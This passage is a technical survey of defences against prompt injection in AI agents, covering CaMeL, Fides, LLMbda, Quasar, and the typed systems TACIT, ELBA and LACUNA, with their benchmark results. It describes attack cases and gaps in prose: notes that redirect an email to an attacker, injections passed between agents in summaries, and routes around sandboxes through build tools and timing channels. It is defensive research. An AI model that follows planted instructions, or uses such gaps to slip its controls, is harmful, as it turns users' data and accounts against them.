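Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. An agent that summarises contracts receives the user's request and the contracts together, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which sentences it should follow. If it follows an instruction planted in a contract, it becomes a confused deputy. Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as a command.

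Many defences train a model to resist such instructions or use a second model to detect them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) objects that a filter stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Another approach is to assume that any model reading untrusted text may be fooled, and to limit the harm it can then do.

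### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to call, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them under names such as `$VAR1`. To summarise a contract:

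1. The privileged model asks for the contract. The controller fetches the text and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model receives only the two names. An instruction hidden in the contract reaches the quarantined model, which can at most write a false summary. The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model only if it can check that answer against a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

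Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A false summary might also persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness, that an attacker can change the data a plan uses without changing the plan. Suppose Ann asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model can plan the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from them, and an instruction in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The agent would then send the document to the attacker.

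### How CaMeL tracks a document

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning") to protect the data as well as the plan. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a program in a small subset of Python. For Ann's request, it might write:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes, str)
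address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailStr)
doc     = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, doc)
```

The last argument of `ask_quarantined` sets the type of the answer. `EmailStr` accepts only an e-mail address, so the quarantined model cannot return a paragraph of instructions.

CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds of label, one for a value's sources and one for its permitted readers. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas capabilities in E are references that grant access.

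A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rules. If z comes from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can all read and edit the notes, and Ann has shared the document only with Bob:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
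|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| `name` | Notes file | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Notes file | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| `doc` | Notes file, Ann's drive | Ann, Bob |

The notes file is a source of `doc` because the notes determined which document the agent fetched. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the tool's policy. A reasonable policy would require that the recipient be allowed to read the document. If `address` is Bob's, CaMeL sends the e-mail. If text in the notes has caused the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, CaMeL blocks the e-mail or asks Ann. An attacker who changed `name` could make the agent send Bob the wrong document, but only one that Bob is already allowed to read.

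A stricter policy might also require the address to come from a source that only Ann can edit. CaMeL would then interrupt Ann even when the address is correct.

The quarantined model's job is easier than planning, so a smaller model can do it. If that model runs on Ann's own computer, the company that runs the privileged model never receives the notes.

### What the Python subset leaves out

DeepMind's researchers chose Python because models already write it well. Their interpreter parses a plan and evaluates each part itself, so every feature they allow needs a rule for passing on labels. Plans can contain conditions and loops but, as Odersky and colleagues note, cannot define functions or use recursion. These limits make the flow of data through a plan much easier to follow. Odersky and colleagues point out that precisely analyzing a program before it runs can take exponential time if the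 program passes functions around.

The privileged model must also write code to handle results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the exact format of every result to the tool descriptions before CaMeL agents performed reasonably. Developers need to do this only once for each tool.

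Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose replacing the Python subset with a small language designed for security, because they say Python's exceptions, reflection and lack of fixed types make programs hard to analyse. A custom interpreter can simply omit reflection, which pysandbox could not do. Exceptions are a more serious problem, because an error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals something about the secret. The number of times a loop runs can also reveal information about a secret.

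### AgentDojo scores

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It contains 97 tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a task with an injected instruction. Utility is the share of tasks an agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of injections that achieve the attacker's goal.

CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in 2025, according to Tallam and Miller. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. In one, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, and an attacker had changed the document. CaMeL does not try to prevent this. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text, which the benchmark counted as a successful injection.

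Peters-Gill and colleagues later compared CaMeL with undefended agents on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even without CaMeL, these attacks rarely succeeded against the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's protection does not depend on whether the model resists an attack.

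On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30%. The original result was 67%, so such scores depend heavily on the model and set-up.

Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two models, with policies on and off, to separate the effect of the policies from that of the fixed plan. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when policies were off, but 37.5% with either model when they were on. The policies were unnecessary for stopping about two-thirds of the attacks, because those attacks needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call.

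### When the plan depends on the data

Some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance. An agent can plan how to forward three e-mails before reading them, but it can't plan how to do every job on a to-do list until it has read the list. A CaMeL plan can contain an `if`, so data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as ones where the plan depends on data the agent has yet to read, compared with 5% to 10% of the office and travel tasks.

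A model can also write a plan so general that fixing it in advance offers little protection. In Garby and colleagues' tests, a model told to follow the instructions in a file wrote a program with a branch for each tool. Whoever controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, and an injection succeeded when no policies were in place.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides to let an agent plan as it goes. Fides labels the agent's whole conversation with the model as trusted or untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable to keep the conversation trusted. The model may open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks actions such as payments.

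A quarantined model can sometimes make this unnecessary. Suppose an agent must add a meeting to the calendar if any recent e-mail requests one. The agent sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and the privileged model receives only the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without showing its contents to the privileged model. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy that would reject free text can accept it.

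Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | Fides, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With policies on, no attack genuinely succeeded against either agent, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with the stronger model o1. It did worse on travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding the data only made the tasks harder. The tests did not use restricted answers such as yes or no, so they do not show how well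 that method works.

Replanning also uses many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Fides to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two versions had similar utility, but the token overhead was 1.88× for the CaMeL version and 29.6× for the Fides version, which sent the model its full history at every step.

### Policies and approvals

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain policies. Willison finds this worrying and admits that, after two decades of working on application security, he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's permission system. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose three risk levels, with quick confirmation for changes to a user's own files and full checks for irreversible actions such as payments. This would reduce the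 number of prompts, but they did not test it with CaMeL.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual utility scores are unfair to label-based defences. In practice, an agent without such a defence has to ask for approval before consequential actions, but benchmark scores don't count those requests. Kolluri and colleagues instead count the tasks an agent can complete with at most k approvals. Labels help because the agent needs to ask only about actions that the policy does not already allow.

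Prudentia, an agent that extends Fides, tells the model about the policies in advance and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If a harmless e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than Fides. The experiment assumed that users would make the right decisions, but Anthropic's tests showed that people often approve dangerous commands. A user who endorses an e-mail without noticing an injected instruction in it removes the protection from every later step.

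A fixed plan has the advantage that the host can examine all of it before running any of it. *CaMeLoT* checks each plan against rules about the order of actions. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model must repair it before CaMeL runs it.

### Flows the labels miss

CaMeL's labels do not follow every flow of information. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but leaves its label alone if the secret causes the program not to change it, even though the unchanged value also reveals something. Garby and colleagues found this flaw and two others. The code that retries failed plans is outside the interpreter, so CaMeL does not track what each failure reveals. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could also make it count as trusted.

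Odersky and colleagues raise the broader objection that labels disappear once text enters a model's conversation. CaMeL avoids this within a single agent because the privileged model never reads the data. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the problem occurs when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. The first agent included a summary of untrusted data in its request. The second treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the summary and followed an instruction hidden there. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way.

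The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately, and its interpreter rejects any request that contains tool output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. On the benchmark of professional tasks, it lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

LLMbda, the small language that Garby and colleagues designed, labels conversations as well as values. Anything a model writes inherits the label of the conversation it has read, and a program can copy or clear a conversation to keep sensitive work separate. Garby and colleagues proved that secrets cannot affect public results. In simplified form, if inputs x and y differ only in their secrets, then for every public result o

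P(o | x) = P(o | y)

The formula uses probabilities because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, which also cover the interpreter that runs the agent.

LLMbda programs can endorse untrusted data where a task requires it. The model chooses these endorsements while writing the plan, before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2, an agent written in LLMbda completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's score with policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the agent had endorsed a file of payment instructions that an attacker had replaced. The comparison with CaMeL favours LLMbda somewhat, because the LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could use endorsements to get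 past them.

### Quasar

Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed Quasar, a restricted language, mainly to make code actions faster and reduce interruptions. Quasar separates a program's internal calculations from its external calls, such as sending an e-mail or querying another model. Because only external calls can affect the outside world, the host can rearrange the internal calculations freely and needs approval only for the external calls.

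Models had never seen Quasar and wrote it badly, so they write a subset of Python that a compiler translates. The subset has function calls, local variables, `if` and `for`, but no classes. Suppose an agent must find out whether either of two contracts has a penalty clause:

```
found = False
for name in ["acme", "birch"]:
    if has_penalty(name) == "yes":
        found = True
```

A Quasar variable never changes once it has a value, so the compiler creates a new variable for each update. It turns the loop into an operation that passes the latest value from one repetition to the next. Once the list is known, Quasar expands the loop. In Python notation, the result is roughly:

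```
a = has_penalty("acme")
b = has_penalty("birch")
found1 = True if a == "yes" else False
found2 = True if b == "yes" else found1
```

Neither call to `has_penalty` depends on the other's result, so Quasar can run them at the same time or ask the user to approve both at once. It runs a program by repeatedly replacing parts of it with simpler ones and makes each external call as soon as its arguments are known.

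The restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly. In a 2026 revision of the work, programs in the subset correctly answered 71.4% of a set of questions about images, compared with 71.8% for ordinary Python. On AgentDojo the figures were 63.4% and 64.5%. When the compiler rejects a program, the model can correct it before any of it has run, whereas a Python program may fail after sending an e-mail.

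Mell and colleagues compared each translated program with its Python original:

| Benchmark | Fewer approval requests | Less running time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 26% | 18% |
| AgentDojo | 26% | 27% |
| Research across many documents | 97% | 93% |

Results varied widely around the averages for the first two benchmarks because Quasar could combine approvals in only about half of those programs. The research tasks benefited most because they involved many separate calls to other models. Mell and colleagues did not test whether people examine a long list of actions as carefully as a single one. Quasar does not track where data goes, so its approvals do not replace CaMeL's labels.

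To improve reliability, Quasar can let a variable hold several possible answers. If a model is unsure whether the Acme contract has a penalty clause, `a` holds both "yes" and "no", and Quasar follows both branches. If the Birch contract definitely has one, `found2` is true either way, so the doubt about Acme doesn't matter. Mell and colleagues set the models' confidence thresholds so that the final set would miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time. The measured rates were 7.9% for the image questions and 8.6% for AgentDojo. But Quasar was left with more than one possible answer for 58% of the image questions and 84% of the AgentDojo tasks, so in most cases an agent couldn't act on its own.

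## Typed action languages: TACIT, ELBA and LACUNA, 2026

CaMeL's interpreter labels values while a plan runs, so it may detect a forbidden e-mail only after the plan has sent several permitted ones. Quasar's compiler rejected malformed programs in advance but left the decisions about effects to the user. Three systems from 2026 use a compiler to make those decisions. TACIT and LACUNA, from the Swiss university EPFL, use Scala, and ELBA, from the University of California, San Diego, uses Haskell. In each system, the model writes a program that runs only if it passes the compiler's type check. Otherwise, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again.

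A type describes a value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Functions also have types, such as "takes text and returns text". In most languages, a function of that type might also upload the text, but in these systems it can't, because a function that uses the network has a different type from one that only calculates. A host can therefore write part of its policy as a type. The type of Joe-E's image decoder was a simple policy of this kind.

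### TACIT's capture sets

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) is a tool server that accepts Scala programs from any agent that uses MCP. As in E, a guest needs a reference to a capability before it can affect anything outside itself. Scala's compiler also keeps track of which capabilities each value could use and makes this list, the capture set, part of the value's type. Suppose `out` is a capability for writing to a file:

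| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> String` | Takes text, returns text and uses no capabilities |
| `String ->{out} Unit` | Takes text, returns nothing and may use `out` |
| `String => String` | Takes text, returns text and may use any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is pure, which means that it can only calculate. If a program expects a function with capture set D, it will also accept one with capture set C as long as

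C ⊆ D

The compiler therefore accepts a pure function everywhere. Where the program requires a pure function, D is empty, so the compiler rejects any function that could use a capability.

The compiler infers most capture sets. It can also check each function separately, because a function's type contains everything the rest of the program needs to know about its effects. This lets TACIT's guest programs define their own functions and use recursion, unlike CaMeL's. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in this way, although the feature, capture checking, is still experimental.

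### Contracts the agent never reads

For the contract task, an agent could send TACIT this program:

```
requestFileSystem("/home/ann/contracts") {
  val text    = readClassified("/home/ann/contracts/acme.txt")
  val request = text.map(t => "Summarise this contract: " + t)
  val summary = chat(request)
  writeClassified("/home/ann/contracts/summary.txt", summary)

  text.map(t => println(t))        // rejected
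}
```

The host has marked the folder as classified, so `readClassified` returns the contract in a wrapper of type `Classified[String]`. A guest cannot open the wrapper and can only pass a function to `map`, which applies it to the contents and wraps the result again. `map` accepts only pure functions. Adding a few words in front of the contract is pure, so the third line passes.

`chat` sends the wrapped request to a second model that the host trusts, perhaps one on Ann's own computer, and wraps the answer. The model that wrote the program never receives the contract or the summary.

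The last line fails because printing requires a capability. The function inside `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the earlier lines do not run either. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, the compiler stopped one model that tried to print a secret key this way and another that tried to write classified text to a file from inside `map`.

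A guest may call `println(summary)` outside `map`, which shows the summary on Ann's screen but gives the agent's model only `Classified(****)`. The summary stays wrapped if Ann asks a follow-up question, so its text does not enter the model's conversation, where it would lose its labels under CaMeL.

In TACIT, file access ends when the block does. In E, a host that wanted to be able to end a guest's access had to set up a forwarder in advance. If a guest in TACIT tries to return a function that would read `acme.txt` later, the compiler rejects the program, because the function's capture set includes the block's file system and the block's result may not have such a type. TACIT still has to check file paths at run time, because a path is ordinary text and its type does not show which folder it leads to.

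Scala also reduces the work of passing capabilities from function to function, which is a common complaint about E. A function can declare that it needs a file system, and the compiler supplies the one available where the function is called. This is why `readClassified` has no visible file-system argument.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat these rules. A cast, for example, can make the compiler treat a value as having a type with a smaller capture set. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a subset of the language that excludes unchecked casts, reflection and similar features. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* presents this subset as an experimental feature for code from agents and other untrusted sources.

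Guests in safe mode can use a library only if its developers compiled it in safe mode too, or if someone has reviewed it and marked it `@assumeSafe`. The release notes for Scala 3.8.3 list a fix that stops guests from marking their own code this way, which would make the mark worthless.

Safe mode does not track errors, even though an error can reveal information. Almost any operation can cause an error, for instance by dividing by zero or running out of memory, so requiring a capability for each such operation would make the language too cumbersome. The host can instead run guest code inside a construct called `Try`, which turns an error into an ordinary value that the host can inspect or wrap.

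### TACIT's test results

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user asked for the secrets, sometimes while posing as someone with authority. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
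|---|---|---|
| Secure trials, with the wrapper | 100% | 100% |
| Secure trials, without it | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with the wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without it | 83.3% | 88.3% |

The model receives asterisks in place of every secret, so the perfect scores follow almost directly from the design and mainly confirm that the implementation works. Without the wrapper, protection depends on the model. MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with a malicious user, and Sonnet in 2. Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection and partly because it often ran out of time.

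Two benchmarks measured whether agents perform worse when they have to write typed Scala. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each solved more tasks with Scala than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

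Odersky and colleagues credit the gains to typed results and helpful compiler errors. But they compared writing Scala with making single tool calls, and Wang and colleagues had already found that agents do better when they write programs, even in Python. The customer-service functions also returned ordinary values instead of classified ones, so the test measures how writing Scala affects agents' performance, but not how obeying a strict policy affects it.

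AgentDojo comes closer to measuring that cost. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed, with CaMeL's figures taken from its own original tests:

| Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
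| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini-high, TACIT did worse than CaMeL on all four kinds of task, and with Gemini it did worse on two. Odersky and colleagues call the scores comparable, which is fair for banking but not for office tasks, where TACIT scored more than 28 points lower with o4-mini-high. Both systems hide untrusted text from the planning model, so that alone cannot explain the gap. CaMeL's score of 1.4% is so far from its other results that it is weak evidence about the two designs.

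Only one injection succeeded against TACIT, and it was another case of an agent quoting a hotel review. The capture sets may not account for all of this protection. The test instructions warned the models that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that functions that send money or messages counted as pure. If so, the protection came mostly from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, as in Willison's two-model pattern.

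### ELBA's effect types

Haskell has separated calculation from effects for decades. A Haskell function that reads a file or contacts a server has a result type marked `IO`. If a host asks an agent for a program of type `Int`, the program can only calculate a whole number. If any part of the program deleted a file, its type would become `IO Int` and the compiler would reject it.

A host can also define narrower marks than `IO`. Zhou and colleagues include one called `RIO`, for programs that may use files only in permitted folders. With it, a simple contract summariser might be:

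```
summarise :: Path -> Path -> RIO ()
summarise contracts summary = do
  text <- readRIO (contracts // "acme.txt")
  writeRIO summary (take 200 text)
  writeFile "/tmp/copy.txt" text      -- rejected: IO, not RIO
```

A `Path` is a capability. The guest cannot create one from text, and can only narrow a `Path` it already has by adding a name with `//`. ELBA checks at run time that the result is still inside the permitted folder, even if the folder contains links that lead outside it.

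The bibliography agent uses the same method. Its mark, `BibIO`, allows only the three library functions, and the function that appends an entry accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which a guest can create only by fetching an entry from DBLP. In a test on 100 topics with the model Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent that searched the web and wrote the entries itself got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The combined fetch-and-append tool would also have prevented those errors.

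An ELBA program can call another agent, which lets it look at a search result before deciding what to do next. The compiler infers the type of the nested call from its position. An agent called inside a `BibIO` program must also produce a `BibIO` program, so an agent can give a sub-agent fewer rights than it has but never more.

Zhou and colleagues prove that calling agents does not weaken any guarantee of this kind. Let traces(e) be the possible sequences of outside actions of a program e, and suppose the language guarantees some property P for every program of type t that calls no agents:

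if e : t, then P(traces(e))

If a program of type t does call agents, the proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, checks the code's type and runs it if it passes. The new program has the same type and traces but no agent calls, so P holds for its traces and therefore for the original's. The proof handles nested agents one level at a time and assumes a limit on the nesting. It assumes nothing about the model, which could be incompetent or hostile.

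### Labels in ELBA

Marks such as `RIO` control which effects a program can have, but they do not track where a contract's text goes. ELBA tracks this with LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. An LIO program has a current label, which covers the sources of everything the program has read. When the program tries to write, LIO compares this label with the label of the destination. The compiler ensures that the guest uses only LIO's functions, but LIO compares the labels at run time. An ELBA agent can therefore fail halfway through a task, as a CaMeL plan can.

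One label for a whole program is crude, as ADEPT and AeonBox showed. LIO lets a program run part of its work separately and receive the result in a sealed value, so the program's own label doesn't change. For example, a sub-agent can read an untrusted web page and draft a message. The main agent passes the sealed draft to the function that sends messages, which checks the draft's label. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, which had no tools, ELBA's sub-agent can use any tool that its label still permits.

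### A forced injection

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. All the models resisted all the ordinary injections, with or without policies, so those attacks could not show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, the software removed its real task and gave it only that text, so the attacker's instruction became its task. They repeated the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times, for 735 trials per model:

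| Model | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, with policy | Attacks resisted, no policy | Tasks completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 351 | 425 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 312 | 460 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 338 | 621 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 294 | 540 | 494 |

This is better evidence than the usual scores because the result with policies does not depend on the model detecting the attack. The figure of 735 depends partly on judgement. AgentDojo counted 29 of these trials as successful attacks because an agent had opened a fixed web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed each one and found that no data had leaked.

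The policy reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 67%–76% to 40%–48%. Even when nobody attacked, they completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy and 14 to 18 without it. Some legitimate tasks require an agent to read something untrusted and then do something privileged, and the policy forbids this sequence regardless of what the untrusted text contains.

CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks under its own policies. ELBA completed more because the tasks suited it, since an agent cannot fully plan many of the Slack tasks in advance. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mostly because it calls the model again as it reads.

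### The upkeep of Safe Haskell

Haskell has its own ways around the type system, such as the standard function `unsafePerformIO`, which makes an effectful operation look like a pure calculation. ELBA can exclude it by compiling guests in Safe Haskell, a restricted mode of GHC, the main Haskell compiler. *Safe Haskell*, in GHC's manual, gives the example of an untrusted plug-in that may use only approved files. It also warns that the mode gives no protection during compilation, when certain compiler options can start other programs. A host that compiles guests must therefore control those options itself.

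Safe Haskell has been hard to maintain. Hécate (2022), in *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, explains that GHC's developers have to explicitly forbid each unsafe language feature. They had long forbidden one such feature but did not forbid DerivingVia, a close relative, until May 2021. Safe Haskell therefore relies partly on a blocklist of language features, as Python's sandboxes do. *Safe Haskell?*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, says it is unclear which of the promised guarantees GHC provides.

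Hécate proposed either dropping most of Safe Haskell or putting much more work into it. Richard, a participant in the discussion, replied that removing it did not seem worthwhile. Its known users were mostly programs that run Haskell code from strangers, such as the chat program Lambdabot. Java's developers had faced the same choice with the Security Manager and dropped it. Agents could give Safe Haskell many more users, but ELBA is only a research prototype.

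### LACUNA's typed holes

In TACIT, a separate piece of software runs the agent and sends its programs to be checked. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the agent inside an ordinary Scala program instead. The developer leaves a hole in the program, with a type and a description:

```
val count: Int =
  agent("Add each contract's first line to the summary. Return how many there were.")
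```

When the program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the description, the type `Int`, the surrounding code and a list of the names available there. The compiler then checks the model's answer as if the developer had typed it at that point. Suppose the answer is:

```
for name <- names do summary.append(firstLine(name))
s"${names.length} contracts"       // text, not a whole number
```

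The second line has the wrong type, so LACUNA rejects both lines and adds nothing to the summary. In Python, the loop would already have changed the summary by the time the error appeared, and the model's next attempt might add every line again.

The code in a hole can contain further holes, so a model can split a job into parts, run them in parallel or send some to a cheaper model, all in ordinary Scala. With capture checking on, the capabilities available at a hole also limit what the agent can do. A developer can supply a file at one hole and a network connection at another. TACIT's wrapper works here too. A trusted local model can write new code inside `map` after seeing the classified text, while TACIT's planning model has to write that code without seeing the text.

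LACUNA's results were weaker than TACIT's. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a large loss, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as "on par". A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. TACIT's gains on the same benchmark therefore do not extend to every typed design, although the models and settings also differed. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, LACUNA's best score was 27.1%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that type checking did not reduce accuracy there, but they ran no untyped version for comparison.

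On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight combinations of model and task type. But eight injections succeeded in about 1,900 trials. The compiler cannot stop an injected instruction that uses only capabilities the developer supplied for the real task, so supplying too many weakens the protection.

### Do models remove the cost of a new language?

E required programmers to learn a new language, and few did. A model can instead read a description of the language at the start of each task. Public examples of Scala's capture checking are scarce, but only 0.32% to 7.93% of the programs that models wrote for TACIT on τ²-bench needed a retry. Those programs usually passed after one or two more attempts, and each check took less than a second. Many of the mistakes involved ordinary Scala, such as the special meaning of a dollar sign inside text. ELBA's agents needed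 an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs ended because the model kept writing programs that failed the check.

LACUNA's tests included harder cases. If the compiler rejects a share p of all the programs a model writes, the model has to write on average

1 / (1 − p)

programs for each one that runs:

| Model and tasks | Rejected | Programs written per accepted program |
|---|---|---|
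| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, shop | 3.2% | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, research questions | 8.6% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, shop | 22.4% | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone company | 89% | 9.1 |

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes partly from how little Scala is in models' training data. That cannot be the only cause, because Gemini wrote acceptable Scala for the shop. It also solved only 15.8% of the telephone company's tasks with ordinary tool calls, so those tasks were hard for it regardless of format. Models had more difficulty with Quasar, which was new to them. These results suggest that a capable model can use an uncommon language if the language resembles one it knows and comes with a short description of a small library.

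Someone still has to build that library. TACIT's shared part is about 1,000 lines of Scala and requires a programmer who understands capture checking. Each new field, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more lines, which agents can help write. People also have to be able to read the agent's programs, which Odersky and colleagues give as a reason to prefer an established language over a new one.

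The loss of existing libraries, which probably hurt Joe-E most, is still a problem. A TACIT guest can use most of Scala's standard library, but everything else needs a review or a wrapper. This matters little to an agent that mainly calls a dozen business functions, but more to one that repairs software, because that work involves compilers, test programs and shell commands.

### Outside the compiler's reach

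TACIT can let an agent run such commands from a list, but its guarantees end when another program starts. Odersky and colleagues recommend limiting the list to specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding an operating-system sandbox. Such a list is hard to write, as `sbt` shows. It builds Scala projects by running code in the project's own files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files and then run `sbt` can run code that never passed through safe mode.

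The compiler also relies on the judgment of whoever marks a library as safe. In an example from the Scala documentation, a mail function marked safe by hand shows the user each message and asks for permission before sending it. If its author left out the permission request, guest code could send mail freely and the program would still type-check. Safe Haskell has a similar mark, "Trustworthy", which a module's author applies. GHC can require the host to list the packages it trusts, but GHC does not check that the trust is justified.

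VirtusLab, a software company, says that such libraries can contain run-time checks, for example a web client that blocks addresses outside an approved list. This makes safe mode more useful but adds hand-written code to the trusted base.

TACIT's trusted local model is also part of that base. The types ensure that it receives no capabilities, but they cannot guarantee that the service behind it keeps no copy of each contract afterwards, as Lampson's customer would have wanted. The compiler may also contain errors. Researchers have computer-checked proofs for the core of capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides all its intended guarantees. The release notes for a test version of Scala 3.8.4 list further fixes to safe mode's checks.

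Odersky and colleagues exclude covert channels from TACIT's guarantees, so an agent could learn something about a contract from how long a pure function takes to process it. None of the three type systems limits running time, and LACUNA's tests needed separate caps on time and on the number of nested holes.

### Permitted mistakes

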